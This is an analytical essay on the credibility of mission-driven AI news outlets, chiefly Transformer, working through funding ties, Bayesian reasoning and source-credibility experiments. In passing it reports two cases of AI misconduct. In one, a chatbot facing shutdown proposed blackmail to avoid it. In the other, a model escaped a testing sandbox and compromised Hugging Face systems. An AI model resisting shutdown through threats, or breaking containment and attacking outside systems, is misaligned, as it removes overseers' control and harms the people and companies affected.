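# Can openly mission-driven media stay credible on contested AI risk claims?

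## What a mission-driven outlet is, and what it means for one to be credible

A mission-driven outlet is a news organisation whose stated purpose is to draw attention to a cause or problem. Several such outlets now cover artificial intelligence (AI), and some of the people who run them think that advanced AI could do enormous harm, even cause human extinction. Donors who share that worry often fund the outlets. Opponents in the AI industry call these people "doomers", and some of those opponents own or support media channels too. So a reader who wants to know how dangerous AI is gets much of the news from people who have already taken a position on it. An outlet's credibility can mean how far readers believe it or how far they should believe it, and readers may believe an outlet that doesn't deserve it.

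### Transformer's stated view, strong and weak

Transformer covers the politics of AI, mainly for policymakers, and its editor has published two versions of its position, one much stronger than the other. Shakeel Hashim, a former news editor at The Economist, opened it to the public in 2024 as a weekly newsletter. His launch statement called it "unashamedly opinionated" and said he did not believe in hiding his opinions for the sake of "objectivity". One of those opinions was that AI needs regulation. He also listed his conflicts of interest. He had advised many AI safety organisations on communications and had run communications at the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity close to the AI safety movement. The Tarbell Fellowship, which supports journalists who cover AI, paid for his work, partly with money from Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety. Neither funder had any editorial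 control, he wrote, "but the potential for bias is there."

By September 2025 Transformer had a staff, and Transformer's *Editorial standards and ethics* (2025) put a much weaker institutional view in place of the founder's. The editors see a "non-negligible chance" that society might be close to transformative AI, meaning tools that would radically reshape it, and "a chance" that such technology could pose societal-scale risks. They do not claim to know how likely any of this is. Beyond these core views, they write, the only correct response is "deep uncertainty". (The page still carries its September 2025 date, although its contact list includes Veronica Irwin, whose hiring Roush (2026), in *Transformer hires Irwin as senior AI policy reporter*, reported in February 2026. Somebody has edited it since. But the line about not knowing the odds also appears, word for word, in the note with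 which Hashim relaunched Transformer.)

This is an easy position to hold, even for someone who puts the odds of transformative AI at 3% over the next few decades or someone who opposes every AI bill in Congress. From "this might be a very big deal" a reader can guess which subjects Transformer will pick, as the editors acknowledge when they describe covering AI "through that lens". The 2024 statement that "we need to regulate it" rules out anyone who opposes regulation, and a reader can guess from it which side an article about a bill will take.

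The wording of Transformer's stated view has softened, but the view itself may not have. Hashim still argues for legislation under his own name, calling on Congress in *A secret AI framework won't work* to bring AI governance under legislative control. The lead item of Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* opens with the charge that opponents of regulation have "done everything they can" to keep Washington from governing the technology, which someone who had read only the standards page would not expect. Most of this difference probably has an innocent explanation. A newsroom of several people cannot honestly sign one man's opinions, the standards page encourages staff to share their own, and the relaunch added an opinion section for outside writers. Still, readers now learn less about the coverage from the institution's stated view than from the editor's columns.

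### Holding a view, taking money, campaigning

Arguments about outlets like this one tend to conflate holding a view, taking money from people who hold it, and campaigning for a policy, but an outlet can do one without the others.

A media outlet can take money from a group without sharing its views. ControlAI, a British nonprofit that wants a ban on superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human), sponsored an episode of the YouTube programme SciShow that drew 1.8 million views. Its host, Hank Green, takes the arguments seriously but leans toward thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026). The Tarbell Center, which also publishes Transformer, is giving the American public broadcaster NPR $480,000 for its video podcast "Machine Gods" and $250,000 for one of its reporting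 desks, according to Editor and Publisher's *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism*. A listener can't tell from those grants alone what the hosts think of extinction. AI companies also give to newsrooms. OpenAI has renewed a partnership worth more than $5 million with the American Journalism Project, whose *The Product & AI Studio expands with renewed OpenAI support* describes help for local newsrooms in using AI tools, rather than funding for coverage of AI.

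An outlet can also have a view without having a donor. Pirate Wires, a media company that covers technology and politics, has an openly "optimistic, aspirational" science and technology section. Its editor-in-chief, Solana, keeps the publication behind a paywall because he thinks chasing advertising revenue flattens writing into a single voice, though subscribers also push a publication toward what they already like. In *Making the Media Great Again*, the investor Lonsdale, who calls himself a supporter of the magazine Arena, describes its mission as "bold optimism, celebrating the builders". Arena is as mission-driven as Transformer, but its mission is the opposite.

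Campaigning differs from both in how it measures success. In *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget*, ControlAI's leaders, Miotti, Amadori and Alfour, report 120 lawmakers who publicly support their campaign statement and, in Britain, 21 public declarations by lawmakers they had briefed. The three want targets so clear that a new graduate can take one and "make it go up". They speak only about extinction, not other AI risks, because they think a vague dislike of AI leads to half-measures. This is reasonable for a campaign, but a newsroom with the same targets would have a reason to drop any true story that lost it signatures. The industry has its own campaigners. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) describes Build American AI, an offshoot of a pro-AI super PAC, and its plan to advertise for federal rather than state regulation.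 Hashim's columns are close to campaigning because he argues for laws in them, but nobody measures Transformer by whether those laws pass.

The hardest channel to classify is TBPN, a daily talk show about technology that is popular in Silicon Valley. When it bought the show in April 2026, OpenAI (2026) promised that TBPN would keep choosing its own guests and making its own editorial decisions. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that he did not expect the hosts to "go any easier on us", as Axios' *OpenAI acquires tech talk show TBPN* (2026) reported. But the show reports to Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, and its team will also help with the company's marketing. It is also winding down its advertising business, according to TheWrap's *OpenAI Acquires Tech Talk Show TBPN in Major Move Into Media*, which leaves it more dependent on OpenAI. The announcement contains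 no stated view on AI risks, but OpenAI has a very large interest in how those risks are judged.

OpenAI promises a firewall, a set of rules that keep funders out of decisions about what reporters cover and how. Transformer also has one, and its standards page bars funders from choosing or reviewing stories. Its main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Readers cannot inspect either firewall, but the funders have different ties to the outlets. OpenAI owns TBPN, which covers OpenAI and whose staff do promotional work for it. Coefficient Giving also has a link to the AI industry, because Dustin Moskovitz, whose philanthropy it is, was an early investor in OpenAI's rival Anthropic. Transformer promises to disclose its relationship with its funders when it reports on them.

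Even if funders have no say over an outlet's conclusions, they can still pay to influence which topics it covers. The Frame Fellowship, an eight-week programme in Berkeley for video creators, required that 60% of their output during the programme deal with AI's effects on society. A fellow could meet that rule with videos about jobs, as one largely did, and say whatever she liked about them, but her audience would still hear more about AI than it otherwise would have.

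### Credibility and reliability

Credibility is how believable an audience finds a source, so the same outlet can be very credible to one audience and have almost no credibility with another. It depends partly on expertise, the perceived ability to know the truth of the matter, and partly on trustworthiness, the perception that the source says what it believes. Readers also judge whether a source is biased, meaning that its outlook skews its reports in one direction. An honest person can be badly biased, and psychologists have separated bias from dishonesty in experiments.

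A reader could rate Hashim differently on each part of credibility. His expertise is uneven: he follows AI policy daily, but in Filan's interview *Shakeel Hashim on AI Journalism* he said that he spends less time on the technical side. His list of conflicts of interest might make a reader think him honest, but it includes years of work for AI safety groups, which gives the same reader grounds to think him biased. A single question such as "do you trust Transformer?" would combine these judgments into one number.

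Reliability is how often a source's claims are correct and representative, regardless of what anyone thinks of the source. Accurate claims can still be unrepresentative. Suppose researchers run ten safety tests on a new model, and three give alarming results. An outlet that accurately reports only those three makes no factual error but gives its readers a false picture. Transformer's rules deal mostly with correctness. It publishes corrections, notes when it added them, and contacts anyone it criticises before publication. Contacting a criticised company helps a little with selection, since the company can bring up the other seven tests, but a corrections policy doesn't, because the three reports contain no errors.

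Drew Spartz, who runs a YouTube channel about AI safety, told the fellows in Berkeley a story that illustrates the same point. As The Philadelphia Inquirer reported, one of his videos covered an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot facing shutdown had raised blackmail as a way to prevent it. The video flopped. He then changed "blackmail" in the title to "murder", based on a detail deep in Anthropic's paper, and it drew 10 million views. A fact-checker might pass either word because both have a basis in the paper, but "murder" may still not represent the experiment fairly, and the number of views is not evidence either way.

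### Persuasion and backfire

Credibility is a belief about the source, while persuasion and backfire concern the reader's belief about the subject. Suppose a reader puts the chance of an AI catastrophe in her lifetime at 5%, and then reads a warning. If the warning raises her estimate to 8%, it has persuaded her, and if it leaves her at 5%, it has failed. It has backfired only if it moves her away from what it argued, for example by lowering her estimate to 3%. People often use "backfire" for any message that annoyed its audience or changed no minds, which makes backfire look more common than it is. A drop in one reader's estimate doesn't prove that the warning backfired, since she might have drifted to 3% that week anyway. To find out, a researcher has to compare people who read the warning with similar people who did not.

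A reader can distrust a source and still be persuaded by it. She may think Transformer is slanted but change her mind because an article quotes a document she can read herself. She may also remember a claim long after forgetting where she read it. Campaigners count on something like this. Miotti and colleagues roughly estimate that an average person must see each of their key messages seven to ten times to remember it, and they budget for advertising accordingly. Their plan doesn't require that person to think well of ControlAI. Conversely, a loyal subscriber may trust every word without changing her mind, because she already held the view.

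### Claims a reader can check, and claims a reader cannot

With most news, events partly correct readers' opinions of the source. If an outlet predicts the wrong election winner, readers can see the mistake by the next morning. Warnings about AI get much less of this correction, though some get a fair amount.

In July 2026 OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol escaped a testing sandbox, a closed environment for trials, and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Framework Podcast (2026), a policy newsletter, gives the episode one line. That line can be checked, because it names a model, a victim and a rough date, and both companies hold records that could contradict it. OpenAI would also have good reason to deny a false version. But very few readers will ever see the records, and the sources they can read may not be independent. The nonprofit Redwood Research investigated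 the breach, and Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that Redwood runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, the main funder of Transformer. A reader who found the same account from Redwood and in Transformer would have two sources with the same funder. The account could still be right, but confirmation from Hugging Face or OpenAI would be worth more than confirmation from another Coefficient Giving grantee.

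An invented example of the other kind of claim is "there is a 10% chance that AI causes a global catastrophe by 2050." Suppose a rival forecaster puts the chance at 1%. If no catastrophe happens by 2050, the first forecaster will have given that outcome a 90% chance and the second 99%, a ratio of only 1.1 to 1 in the second's favour. A catastrophe would favour the first by ten to one, but that evidence would come too late to be useful. Weather forecasters avoid this problem because they issue hundreds of forecasts, and anyone can count whether it rained on about a tenth of the days to which they gave a 10% chance of rain. There is no comparable set of cases for the arrival of superintelligence.

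Readers can ask for a record on similar questions. ControlAI faced this request after it put its odds of winning a ban on artificial superintelligence (ASI) at about 10% with a budget of $50 million a year. These are odds of political success, not of catastrophe, but the difficulty is the same. A commenter on the LessWrong version, *$50 million a year for a 10% chance to ban ASI*, pointed to a footnote in which ControlAI admitted that the probabilities came "mostly by gut feeling", and asked for past forecasts that had proved accurate.

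Measurements of what current models can do fall between incidents and forecasts. They concern the present, and a specialist can repeat them, but most readers can't judge what a score means. Hashim (2025), in *The unseen acceleration*, concedes that tests of whether AI can automate AI research, or help make biological weapons, are "hard to properly grasp".

Readers who defer to experts still depend on someone to report what the experts think. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, most AI experts in academia and industry say there is no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to the species. Miotti and colleagues write that "the most important figures in AI" are worried about extinction, and that experts can truly form a consensus on only one way to avoid it, which is never to build superintelligence. The newspaper's statement and the claim about worried figures can both be true,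 because the first covers only imminent danger and the most important figures are not most experts. The claim about consensus is much harder to reconcile with the newspaper's account. Readers who saw only one of these summaries would get a very different idea of the field depending on which one it was.

Hashim told Filan that journalists have good reason to be sceptical of claims that AI will soon transform the world, because so many technologists have made similar promises before. He would like them to treat the claim as a hypothetical and ask what would happen to the economy or politics if AI able to do nearly everything a human can arrived in two years. This is a sensible way to report on something nobody can verify, because readers can judge the reasoning without accepting any estimate of how likely the scenario is. But the coverage still reflects the outlet's stated view, since reporters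 have time for only so many hypotheticals, and an editor who devotes a whole publication to this one has already judged it likely enough to matter.

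## How a reader should weigh a report from a source with a known view

A reader who knows which way an outlet leans can correct for it, just as a driver can correct for a speedometer she knows reads high. How much to correct depends on how the leaning affects what the outlet publishes. In simple cases, the reader can use probability theory to calculate the correction exactly.

### Expertise as slope, bias as intercept

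In *Source Credibility in Social Judgment*, Birnbaum and Stegner (1979) compared expertise and bias to the slope and intercept of a line that relates the true value to a source's report. The line is steep for an expert, whose estimates rise and fall with the true value, and nearly flat for an ignorant source, whose estimates barely follow it. Bias moves the whole line up or down by a constant amount. For example, a used-car salesman may know exactly what his cars are worth and still quote $500 too much for each of them. A buyer who knows about the $500 can subtract it to find what a car is worth, but subtracting a constant would not make an ignorant source's estimates useful.

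The two psychologists then studied how people make this correction. In four experiments, 121 students at the University of Illinois priced imaginary used cars. They usually had the "blue book" value, a standard trade price, and an estimate from someone who had inspected the car. This person was a friend of the buyer, a friend of the seller or neither, and some knew more about cars than others. The students first adjusted the estimate for the source's likely bias. When they judged a fair price, they treated $500 from a friend of the seller as about $459, and $500 from a friend of the buyer as about $538. They then averaged the adjusted estimate with the blue book value, giving the estimate more weight when the source knew more about cars.

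Because of this weighting, expertise amplifies the effect of bias. Suppose a car has a blue book value of $450 and a source estimates it at $500. By Birnbaum and Stegner's fitted weights, the judged value differs by about $56 depending on whether an expert source is the buyer's friend or the seller's, but by only about $32 if the source knows little about cars. A reader who thinks Transformer's staff know AI policy well therefore has more reason to correct for their outlook, since their reports count for more in her judgment.

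The students also adjusted in the same direction whatever estimate the source gave. They treated $300 from a friend of the seller as about $267, so a low estimate from that friend reduced the value they put on the car more than the same estimate from a neutral source would have. Birnbaum and Stegner suggest that a nuclear utility's scientist might likewise change more minds than a neutral scientist by saying that reactors are unsafe.

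News seldom comes as a number, though. An outlet either runs an alarming story or doesn't, so a reader can't correct for its bias by subtracting a fixed amount and needs to use probabilities instead.

### A worked example with Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a piece of evidence should change a belief. It is easiest to use with odds. A belief of 30% is the same as odds of 30 to 70, or about 0.43. The rule is then a single multiplication:

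odds after the report = odds before the report × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of getting this report if the claim is true, divided by the probability of getting it if the claim is false. A ratio above 1 raises belief in the claim, a ratio below 1 lowers it, and a ratio of 1 leaves it unchanged.

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that a new AI model is dangerous in some specific way. A neutral outlet and a mission-driven one each investigate and publish either an alarming report or a reassuring one. The neutral outlet publishes an alarming report with probability 0.8 if the claim is true and 0.2 if it is false. Its alarming report therefore has a likelihood ratio of 4, which should raise the reader's odds from 0.43 to 1.71, or a probability of about 63%. The mission-driven outlet hardly ever misses a real danger, so it publishes an alarming report with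 probability 0.95 if the claim is true, but also with probability 0.6 if it is false. Its likelihood ratio is only 1.58, so its alarming report should raise the reader's probability to about 40%.

A reassuring report reverses the ranking. From the neutral outlet it has a ratio of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25, and cuts belief to about 10%. From the mission-driven outlet the ratio is 0.05/0.4, or 0.125, and belief falls to about 5%. The same figures are easier to see as counts. Here both outlets investigate 1,000 such claims, of which 300 are true:

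| Report | Claim true | Claim false | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral outlet, alarming | 240 | 140 | 63% |
| Neutral outlet, reassuring | 60 | 560 | 10% |
| Mission-driven outlet, alarming | 285 | 420 | 40% |
| Mission-driven outlet, reassuring | 15 | 280 | 5% |

The mission-driven outlet's unexpected reassurance is stronger evidence than the neutral outlet's because it wrongly reassures readers about only 15 of the 300 real dangers, against 60 for the neutral outlet. A leaning toward alarm would not produce this effect by itself. An outlet that sounded the alarm in 80% of true cases and 60% of false ones would also lean toward alarm, but its reassurance would have a ratio of 0.5, making it weaker evidence than the neutral outlet's. So "even they say it's safe" is a good argument only about people who would almost certainly have noticed a danger. The same reasoning applies when optimists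 sound the alarm. If a magazine with Arena's outlook did so for 40% of real dangers and only 5% of imaginary ones, its alarm would raise the same reader's estimate that a danger is real from 30% to 77%.

Over all 1,000 claims, the reader's average belief stays at 30% with either outlet. The mission-driven outlet raises belief by about 10 points in 705 cases and lowers it by about 25 in the other 295, and these cancel out. Overcoming Bias' *Calibrate Your Ad Response* illustrates the general rule with car advertisements. It says that if you expect watching one to make you like the car more, you are already reacting wrongly, and that you should like the car less when the company chooses not to show you one. A subscriber who can predict that next month's issues will leave her more worried should either be more worried now or discount the issues more heavily.

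### When the reader misjudges the outlet

If the mission-driven outlet hides its view, the reader takes it for neutral. After an alarming report, she puts the chance that the claim is true at 63% when she should put it at 40%. After a reassuring one, she puts it at 10% instead of 5%. Both errors make her too worried, so over the 1,000 claims her average belief is 47%, although only 30% of the claims are true. An outlet that cared only about spreading alarm would gain by hiding its view, at least until readers found out.

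An exaggerated reputation for bias does damage in the other direction. If the reader thinks that the outlet would sound the alarm regardless, the report is equally probable whether the claim is true or false. The ratio is 1, and she stays at 30%. She loses only ten points on a single report, but the loss grows. Five alarming reports on the same claim, each from separate evidence and with independent errors, would justify a belief of 81%, and she would still be at 30%. (Five reports from one newsroom are rarely that independent, so the proper figure would be lower.)

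Suspicion can also lower the ratio to below 1. Earlier studies had found that negative information about a political candidate sometimes strengthens a voter's good opinion of the candidate, and researchers often took this as a sign of motivated reasoning. *The Effect of Biased Communications On Both Trusting and Suspicious Voters* (Cohen, Redlawsk and Pierce, 2013) describes conditions in which a rational voter who suspects the source would react the same way. For example, if an outlet searches hard for signs of danger and then prints a weak story, a reader may reasonably conclude that it found nothing better.

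An outlet's stated view helps a reader correct for these errors, but it shows only the direction of the bias, not its size. A reader who knows that Transformer sees a "non-negligible chance" of transformative AI can guess that any mistakes will run toward alarm, but she can't tell how often it will raise a false alarm. If she knew only that its false-alarm rate was between 0.3 and 0.9, an alarming report should leave her somewhere between 58% and 31% confident that the alarm is warranted. She needs a record of past reports to narrow that range.

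### Slanting a story and choosing which stories to run

So far the outlet has given a single verdict, alarming or reassuring, but real outlets publish many facts. They can mislead by misdescribing a fact or by choosing which true ones to print. *Media Bias in the Marketplace* (Gentzkow, Shapiro and Stone, 2014) calls these distortion and filtering. Its example is a 2003 battle in the Iraqi city of Samarra. Fox News reported that American forces had killed at least 54 Iraqis and captured eight. The New York Times wrote of "as many as 54" and added that Iraqis disputed the number. Al Jazeera reported that the only bodies at the local hospital were those of civilians. All three accounts could be accurate, yet each would give a reader a very different impression of the battle.

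The two kinds of bias do different harm. Gentzkow and colleagues point out that no reader can learn more from a distorted report than from a truthful one, although someone who knows the exact distortion may be able to undo it, as with the salesman's $500. Filtering has no such ranking. One selection of true facts will suit some readers' decisions and another will suit others', and a selection from the middle of the road has no special claim to be the best. Some filtering is also unavoidable, since no newspaper can print everything. (Gentzkow and colleagues count it as distortion when an outlet sits on a scandal that it could have reported.)

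A reader can use Bayes' rule to measure how much selective reporting distorts her estimate in the earlier example, where an outlet reported only the three alarming results out of ten safety tests. Suppose that a dangerous model fails each test with probability 0.6 and a safe model with probability 0.2, and that the reader initially thinks the model has a 30% chance of being dangerous. Each failure is three times as likely if the model is dangerous, so if she sees only the three failures and takes them for a typical sample, she multiplies her odds by 27 and raises her estimate to 92%. But each of the seven passes is half as likely if the model is dangerous, so all ten results together multiply her odds by 27/128, or about 0.21, and should lower her estimate to 8%.

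When an outlet selects which results to report but reports them accurately, a reader can believe that the model failed test four about as firmly as if a neutral outlet had reported it. A slanted outlet might describe a borderline result as a failure, which would mislead her about that test, and she can protect herself by trusting each such report less. Doing the same with a selective outlet would not help, because she would be doubting true facts. She needs to know how many tests there were. If the outlet reports all three failures and she knows that the researchers ran ten tests, she can work out that the model passed the other seven.

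Often a reader won't know how many tests were run. She may know only that the outlet looks through about ten results and will report an alarming one if there is any. At least one failure is then almost certain with a dangerous model and 89% likely with a safe one. Because a failure is only 1.12 times as likely with a dangerous model, one true, accurately reported failure should raise her estimate that the model is dangerous from 30% to just 32%. If the outlet found no failure to report, that would be close to proof that the model was safe, but few readers notice the absence of a story.

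*Persistent Media Bias* (Baron, 2004) sets out a theory in which rational citizens rely less on news that may be biased, and in which bias makes some stories more likely to appear than others. An outlet like Transformer corrects its errors and states its point of view. A reader should probably discount its individual facts only a little, but be rather more skeptical of the overall impression they create.

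### When biased advice is worth more than neutral advice

A reader who has a decision to make may do better with the biased outlet in the example, even though the neutral outlet's alarms are right more often. Calvert (1985), in *The value of biased information*, showed this for political leaders and their advisers. In some reasonable circumstances, a rational leader should choose advice that leans toward what she already thinks, even if biased advice is no easier to get and has no value in itself.

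Advice is useful only if it can change what somebody does. Suppose a legislator wants a safeguard on any model with more than a 7% chance of being dangerous, and her current estimate is 30%. A report from the neutral outlet could move her estimate to 63% or 10%, but she would want the safeguard either way. A reassuring report from the mission-driven outlet would lower it to 5%, and she would drop the requirement. For her colleague, who would act only above 50%, the neutral outlet is the useful one. Its alarming report would persuade him to act, while one from the mission-driven outlet would raise his estimate to 40% at most.

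*When biased advice is a good thing* (Myers, 1998) applies Calvert's argument to foreign policy, where an unexpected recommendation from a biased adviser can warn a leader about a harmful plan in a way that a neutral adviser cannot. Gentzkow and colleagues extend the argument to news, where readers who lean to one side may get more use from an outlet that leans the same way. Cautious people who subscribe to a cautious outlet may therefore be reading sensibly, and a like-minded audience is weak evidence that an outlet tells people what they want to hear.

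All of this depends on the outlet's willingness to publish unwelcome reports. The mission-driven outlet in the example reassures its readers in 295 cases out of 1,000. If it never did, it would be useless to both legislators. The usefulness of a biased source also has limits in theory. In *The Choice of Political Advisors*, Migrow, Park and Squintani (2025) consider a leader who can consult an ally or a better-informed adviser with a stronger bias. As that bias grows, the leader may first drop the ally to keep the informed adviser truthful, but she eventually replaces the informed adviser.

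### Evidence from newspaper endorsements

Readers seem to make roughly this kind of correction when newspapers endorse presidential candidates. In *Media Bias and Influence*, Chiang and Knight (2011) found that endorsements move voters, but less so when voters would have expected that endorsement from that newspaper. Endorsements are a good test because each has a date, so the researchers could compare a newspaper's readers before and after it.

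In the working-paper version of *Media Bias and Influence* (2008), Knight and Chiang used surveys from the 2000 and 2004 campaigns that had asked 32,014 people how they would vote and which newspaper they read most. They used the politics of each paper's readers and the identity of its owner to estimate the probability that it would endorse the Democrat, and from that calculated how credible its actual endorsement was. They estimated that the New York Times's endorsement of Al Gore in 2000, which had a probability of 90%, won over about 0.5% of its readers. The Denver Post's endorsement of Gore, which had a probability of just 35%, won over 3.1%. The Chicago Sun-Times's unexpected endorsement of George W. Bush won over 2.7%.

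Knight and Chiang found that an endorsement's credibility had a larger effect when they looked only at readers who called themselves moderates. They ran this check because readers of a very partisan paper might already have made up their minds, so that nothing printed there could move them. When they separated the effect of an endorsement's credibility from the effect of there being an endorsement at all, credibility mattered and the bare endorsement had no detectable effect. They conclude that voters filter out the bias completely, in which case a slanted newspaper can't systematically help its side.

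This is encouraging, but the estimates are uncertain. The figures for individual papers, including the 3.1% shift in Denver, come from one formula fitted to all the papers rather than from separate measurements. Most of the evidence comes from the 2004 election, and for 2000 alone the effect of credibility is too small to distinguish from zero. The estimates are also too imprecise to rule out the possibility that readers filter out only part of the bias. Many newspaper readers had also known their paper's politics for years, an advantage that readers of AI news often lack.

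### Judging a source by what it claims

The examples above treat the outlet's error rates as known, but a reader often has to judge the claim and the source at the same time. If the claim sounds absurd, she will think less of whoever made it. *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (Collins, Hahn and colleagues, 2018) describes a simple model of this by the philosophers Bovens and Hartmann. A source is either reliable, in which case it reports the truth, or unreliable, in which case its reports are random. After each report, the reader updates both her belief in the claim and her belief that the source is reliable.

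Three readers know nothing about an outlet and give it a 50% chance of being reliable. The outlet then publishes an extreme claim, for instance that a certain kind of AI would probably kill everyone. By the model's rules:

| Belief in the claim before | Belief in the claim after | Belief that the outlet is reliable, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 92% | 62% |
| 30% | 56% | 38% |
| 2% | 6% | 4% |

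The reader who started at 2% barely changes her belief in the claim and loses almost all trust in the outlet, while the reader who started at 80% now trusts it more. Neither has made a mistake in reasoning. A good reputation reduces the loss of trust but doesn't prevent it. If the most sceptical reader had been 90% sure that the outlet was reliable, the article would have raised her belief in the claim from 2% to 28% and cut her trust in the outlet to 26%.

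The more unlikely a claim seems beforehand, the more credibility a source loses by making it, which is a problem for anyone who warns about extinction. An outlet that is right about something surprising loses as much as one that is talking nonsense, at least until events settle the matter. An outlet could build trust by leading with claims that sceptical readers find easier to accept, but choosing stories for that reason would be another form of selective reporting.

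People do seem to reason in both directions. Collins and colleagues found that participants revised their view of a source based on how expected its claim was, without being prompted. Some of the numbers are in a shorter paper with the same title by Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2015). They showed 91 people claims such as "one of the best remedies against a severe cough is valium", first with no source and then attributed to someone such as a clinical nurse specialist or a drug addict. On a 0 to 10 scale, reliable sources raised belief by 1.9 points on average, and unreliable ones lowered it by 0.7.

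Under the coin-flipping model, an unreliable source should have had no effect. Collins and colleagues take the drop as a sign that people can treat a bad source as "anti-reliable", taking its word as evidence against the claim. If readers did this to outlets they despise, a true warning from such an outlet would make them less worried. Another possible explanation is that participants, who first saw the claim with no source, assumed it came from a fairly sensible one. Learning that it came from a drug addict would then only have removed the excess support they had given the claim.

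### Where readers depart from the model

In the laboratory, people handle biased sources less well than they appear to in the newspaper data. Montanari and Nunnari (2024), in *Audi Alteram Partem*, asked 201 Americans to guess whether a ball from an urn was blue or red, after consulting either a "blue" or a "red" expert. Some blue experts knew the colour and reported it truthfully, while the rest knew nothing and always said blue, so a blue expert who said red had to be right. Even in the version of the game where participants handled this best, they guessed blue after such a report about 15% of the time. Their stated confidence also moved too far after a report that matched the expert's bias and not far enough after one that went against it.

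If news readers do the same, they will give too much weight to a mission-driven outlet's alarms and too little to its reassurances. The outlet's critics usually fear the opposite about discounting. Participants picked their own expert, though, so those who chose a blue one may have differed from the rest. Guessing the colour of a ball for a dollar is also very different from reading about AI. Experiments with speakers who take unexpected positions on real issues are closer to that.

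Participants also paid too little attention to what they knew beforehand. When the red experts were more reliable, participants chose one about three quarters of the time, whether the urn was 60% or 80% blue, even though the blue expert was more useful at 80%. A reader of AI news who makes this mistake will ask which outlet is most reliable without considering how likely the claim was to begin with.

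The used-car experiments suggest that people correct too little for a source's bias when they are on the same side. In their fifth experiment, Birnbaum and Stegner had 60 students judge the same cars as buyers, as sellers and as neutral assessors. The students took about $35 off an estimate from a friend of the seller when they judged as neutral assessors, but only about $15 when they took the seller's side. People who already share an outlet's worries about AI may make the same mistake.

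## Experiments on sources that are honest but biased

Researchers could check whether people had corrected properly for a biased source when the question was the market price of a used car or the colour of a ball in an urn, because those questions have known answers. They can't do this for opinions about AI risk. On contested questions, psychologists instead give people the same article attributed to different sources and compare how far it changes their opinions.

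### Oppenheimer and Pravda on submarines

Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, tested the effect of source credibility on a history class at Yale. Each student read a booklet of four articles on current controversies, each ending with the name of an author or periodical. Most of the class trusted two of the named sources, and few trusted the other two. An article on whether anyone could yet build an atomic submarine named as its source either Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the laboratory that built the atomic bomb, or Pravda, the Soviet Communist Party's newspaper. Hovland and Weiss prepared versions for and against on every topic, using much the same facts, so that either source could have written either version.

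The students had given their opinions five days earlier, in what looked like an unrelated survey. They gave them again straight after reading and once more, without warning, four weeks later. Sixty-one students attended all three times, which left 244 readings to analyse. In the table, "net change" is the share of readings after which a student moved toward the article's position, minus the share after which a student moved away. The percentages in brackets are the share of students who had called that source trustworthy.

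| Topic | Trusted source | Distrusted source | Net change, trusted | Net change, distrusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antihistamines without prescription | Medical journal (95%) | Picture magazine (6%) | 22.6% | 13.3% |
| Atomic submarines | Oppenheimer (94%) | Pravda (1%) | 36.0% | 0.0% |
| Blame for the steel shortage | Planning board bulletin (81%) | Anti-labour columnist (17%) | 22.9% | −3.8% |
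| Future of cinemas | Fortune (89%) | Film-gossip columnist (21%) | 12.9% | 16.7% |
| All topics | | | 23.0% | 6.6% |

The trusted sources were much more persuasive overall, but not on every topic. The gossip columnist was slightly more persuasive than Fortune on the future of cinemas, perhaps because she knew the film business. The negative figure for steel comes from 26 readings and amounts to a single student, so it is weak evidence of backfire.

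Distrust of the source barely affected how well students learned the facts. On a quiz straight after reading, they answered 84% of the questions correctly when the article came from a trusted source and 81.5% when it came from a distrusted one. Their judgment of the conclusions differed far more. Students who already agreed with an article and trusted its source thought its conclusion was justified 72% of the time, compared with 37% for students who did not already agree and read it attributed to a source they distrusted. The quiz tested memory rather than belief, but a sceptical reader of a mission-driven outlet may still remember what it reported.

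Four weeks later, the trusted sources had lost almost half of their effect and the distrusted ones had become more persuasive. The net change was now about 12% for trusted sources and 14% for distrusted ones. Hovland and Weiss thought the students still remembered the arguments but no longer connected them with the source.

The experiment has two gaps that matter for an outlet with a stated view. No participants read the articles without a named source, so the results can't show whether Oppenheimer's name helped or Pravda's hurt. Pravda also differed from Oppenheimer in honesty, expertise and bias, while a reader of Transformer may doubt it on only one of these.

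*The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion* (Kumkale and Albarracín, 2004) pooled 72 sets of results from studies that had measured opinions at least twice after a message. Messages from credible sources were no more persuasive than messages with no information about the source. Kumkale and Albarracín presume that people take a source to be credible unless they learn otherwise. If news readers do the same, an outlet that doesn't state its outlook starts with about as much credibility as a respected outlet, and stating a view risks some of that credibility.

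### What a speaker knows and what he is willing to say

In 1978 Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken separated two reasons for doubting a speaker. *Generality of the causal inference mediation of opinion change* (Wood, 1978) describes the experiment. Students read about a town in the American West whose main employer was polluting a river. Overhauling the company's waste disposal at once might ruin it financially, but a gradual overhaul might do the river permanent harm. A lawyer running for mayor then gave a pro-environment speech.

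Some students learned of the candidate's past ties, either to environmental groups or to industry, which could make them suspect that his own picture of the problem was skewed (a "knowledge bias", or simply bias in this report). Others learned that his audience was either company workers or environmentalists and businesspeople who lived off tourism, which could make them suspect that he was telling the crowd what it wanted to hear (a "reporting bias", or a lack of trustworthiness in this report).

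Both suspicions made the speech less persuasive. When the former ally of environmental groups argued for the river, students thought he was sincere but still doubted that he was right, and he changed fewer opinions than the former ally of industry did with the same message. When the candidate praised clean rivers to environmentalists, students thought he was insincere as well. He was more persuasive to students who believed he had said the same thing to the company's workers.

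Readers of an openly mission-driven outlet may suspect both that the editors' views affect how they interpret the evidence and that the outlet's grants lead them to withhold what a funder would dislike. A firewall addresses this second problem, reporting bias, but does nothing about an editor who sincerely overestimates the danger. A reader who thinks Hashim is honest but wrong about AI has no reason to change her mind when she learns that his funders can't review his stories.

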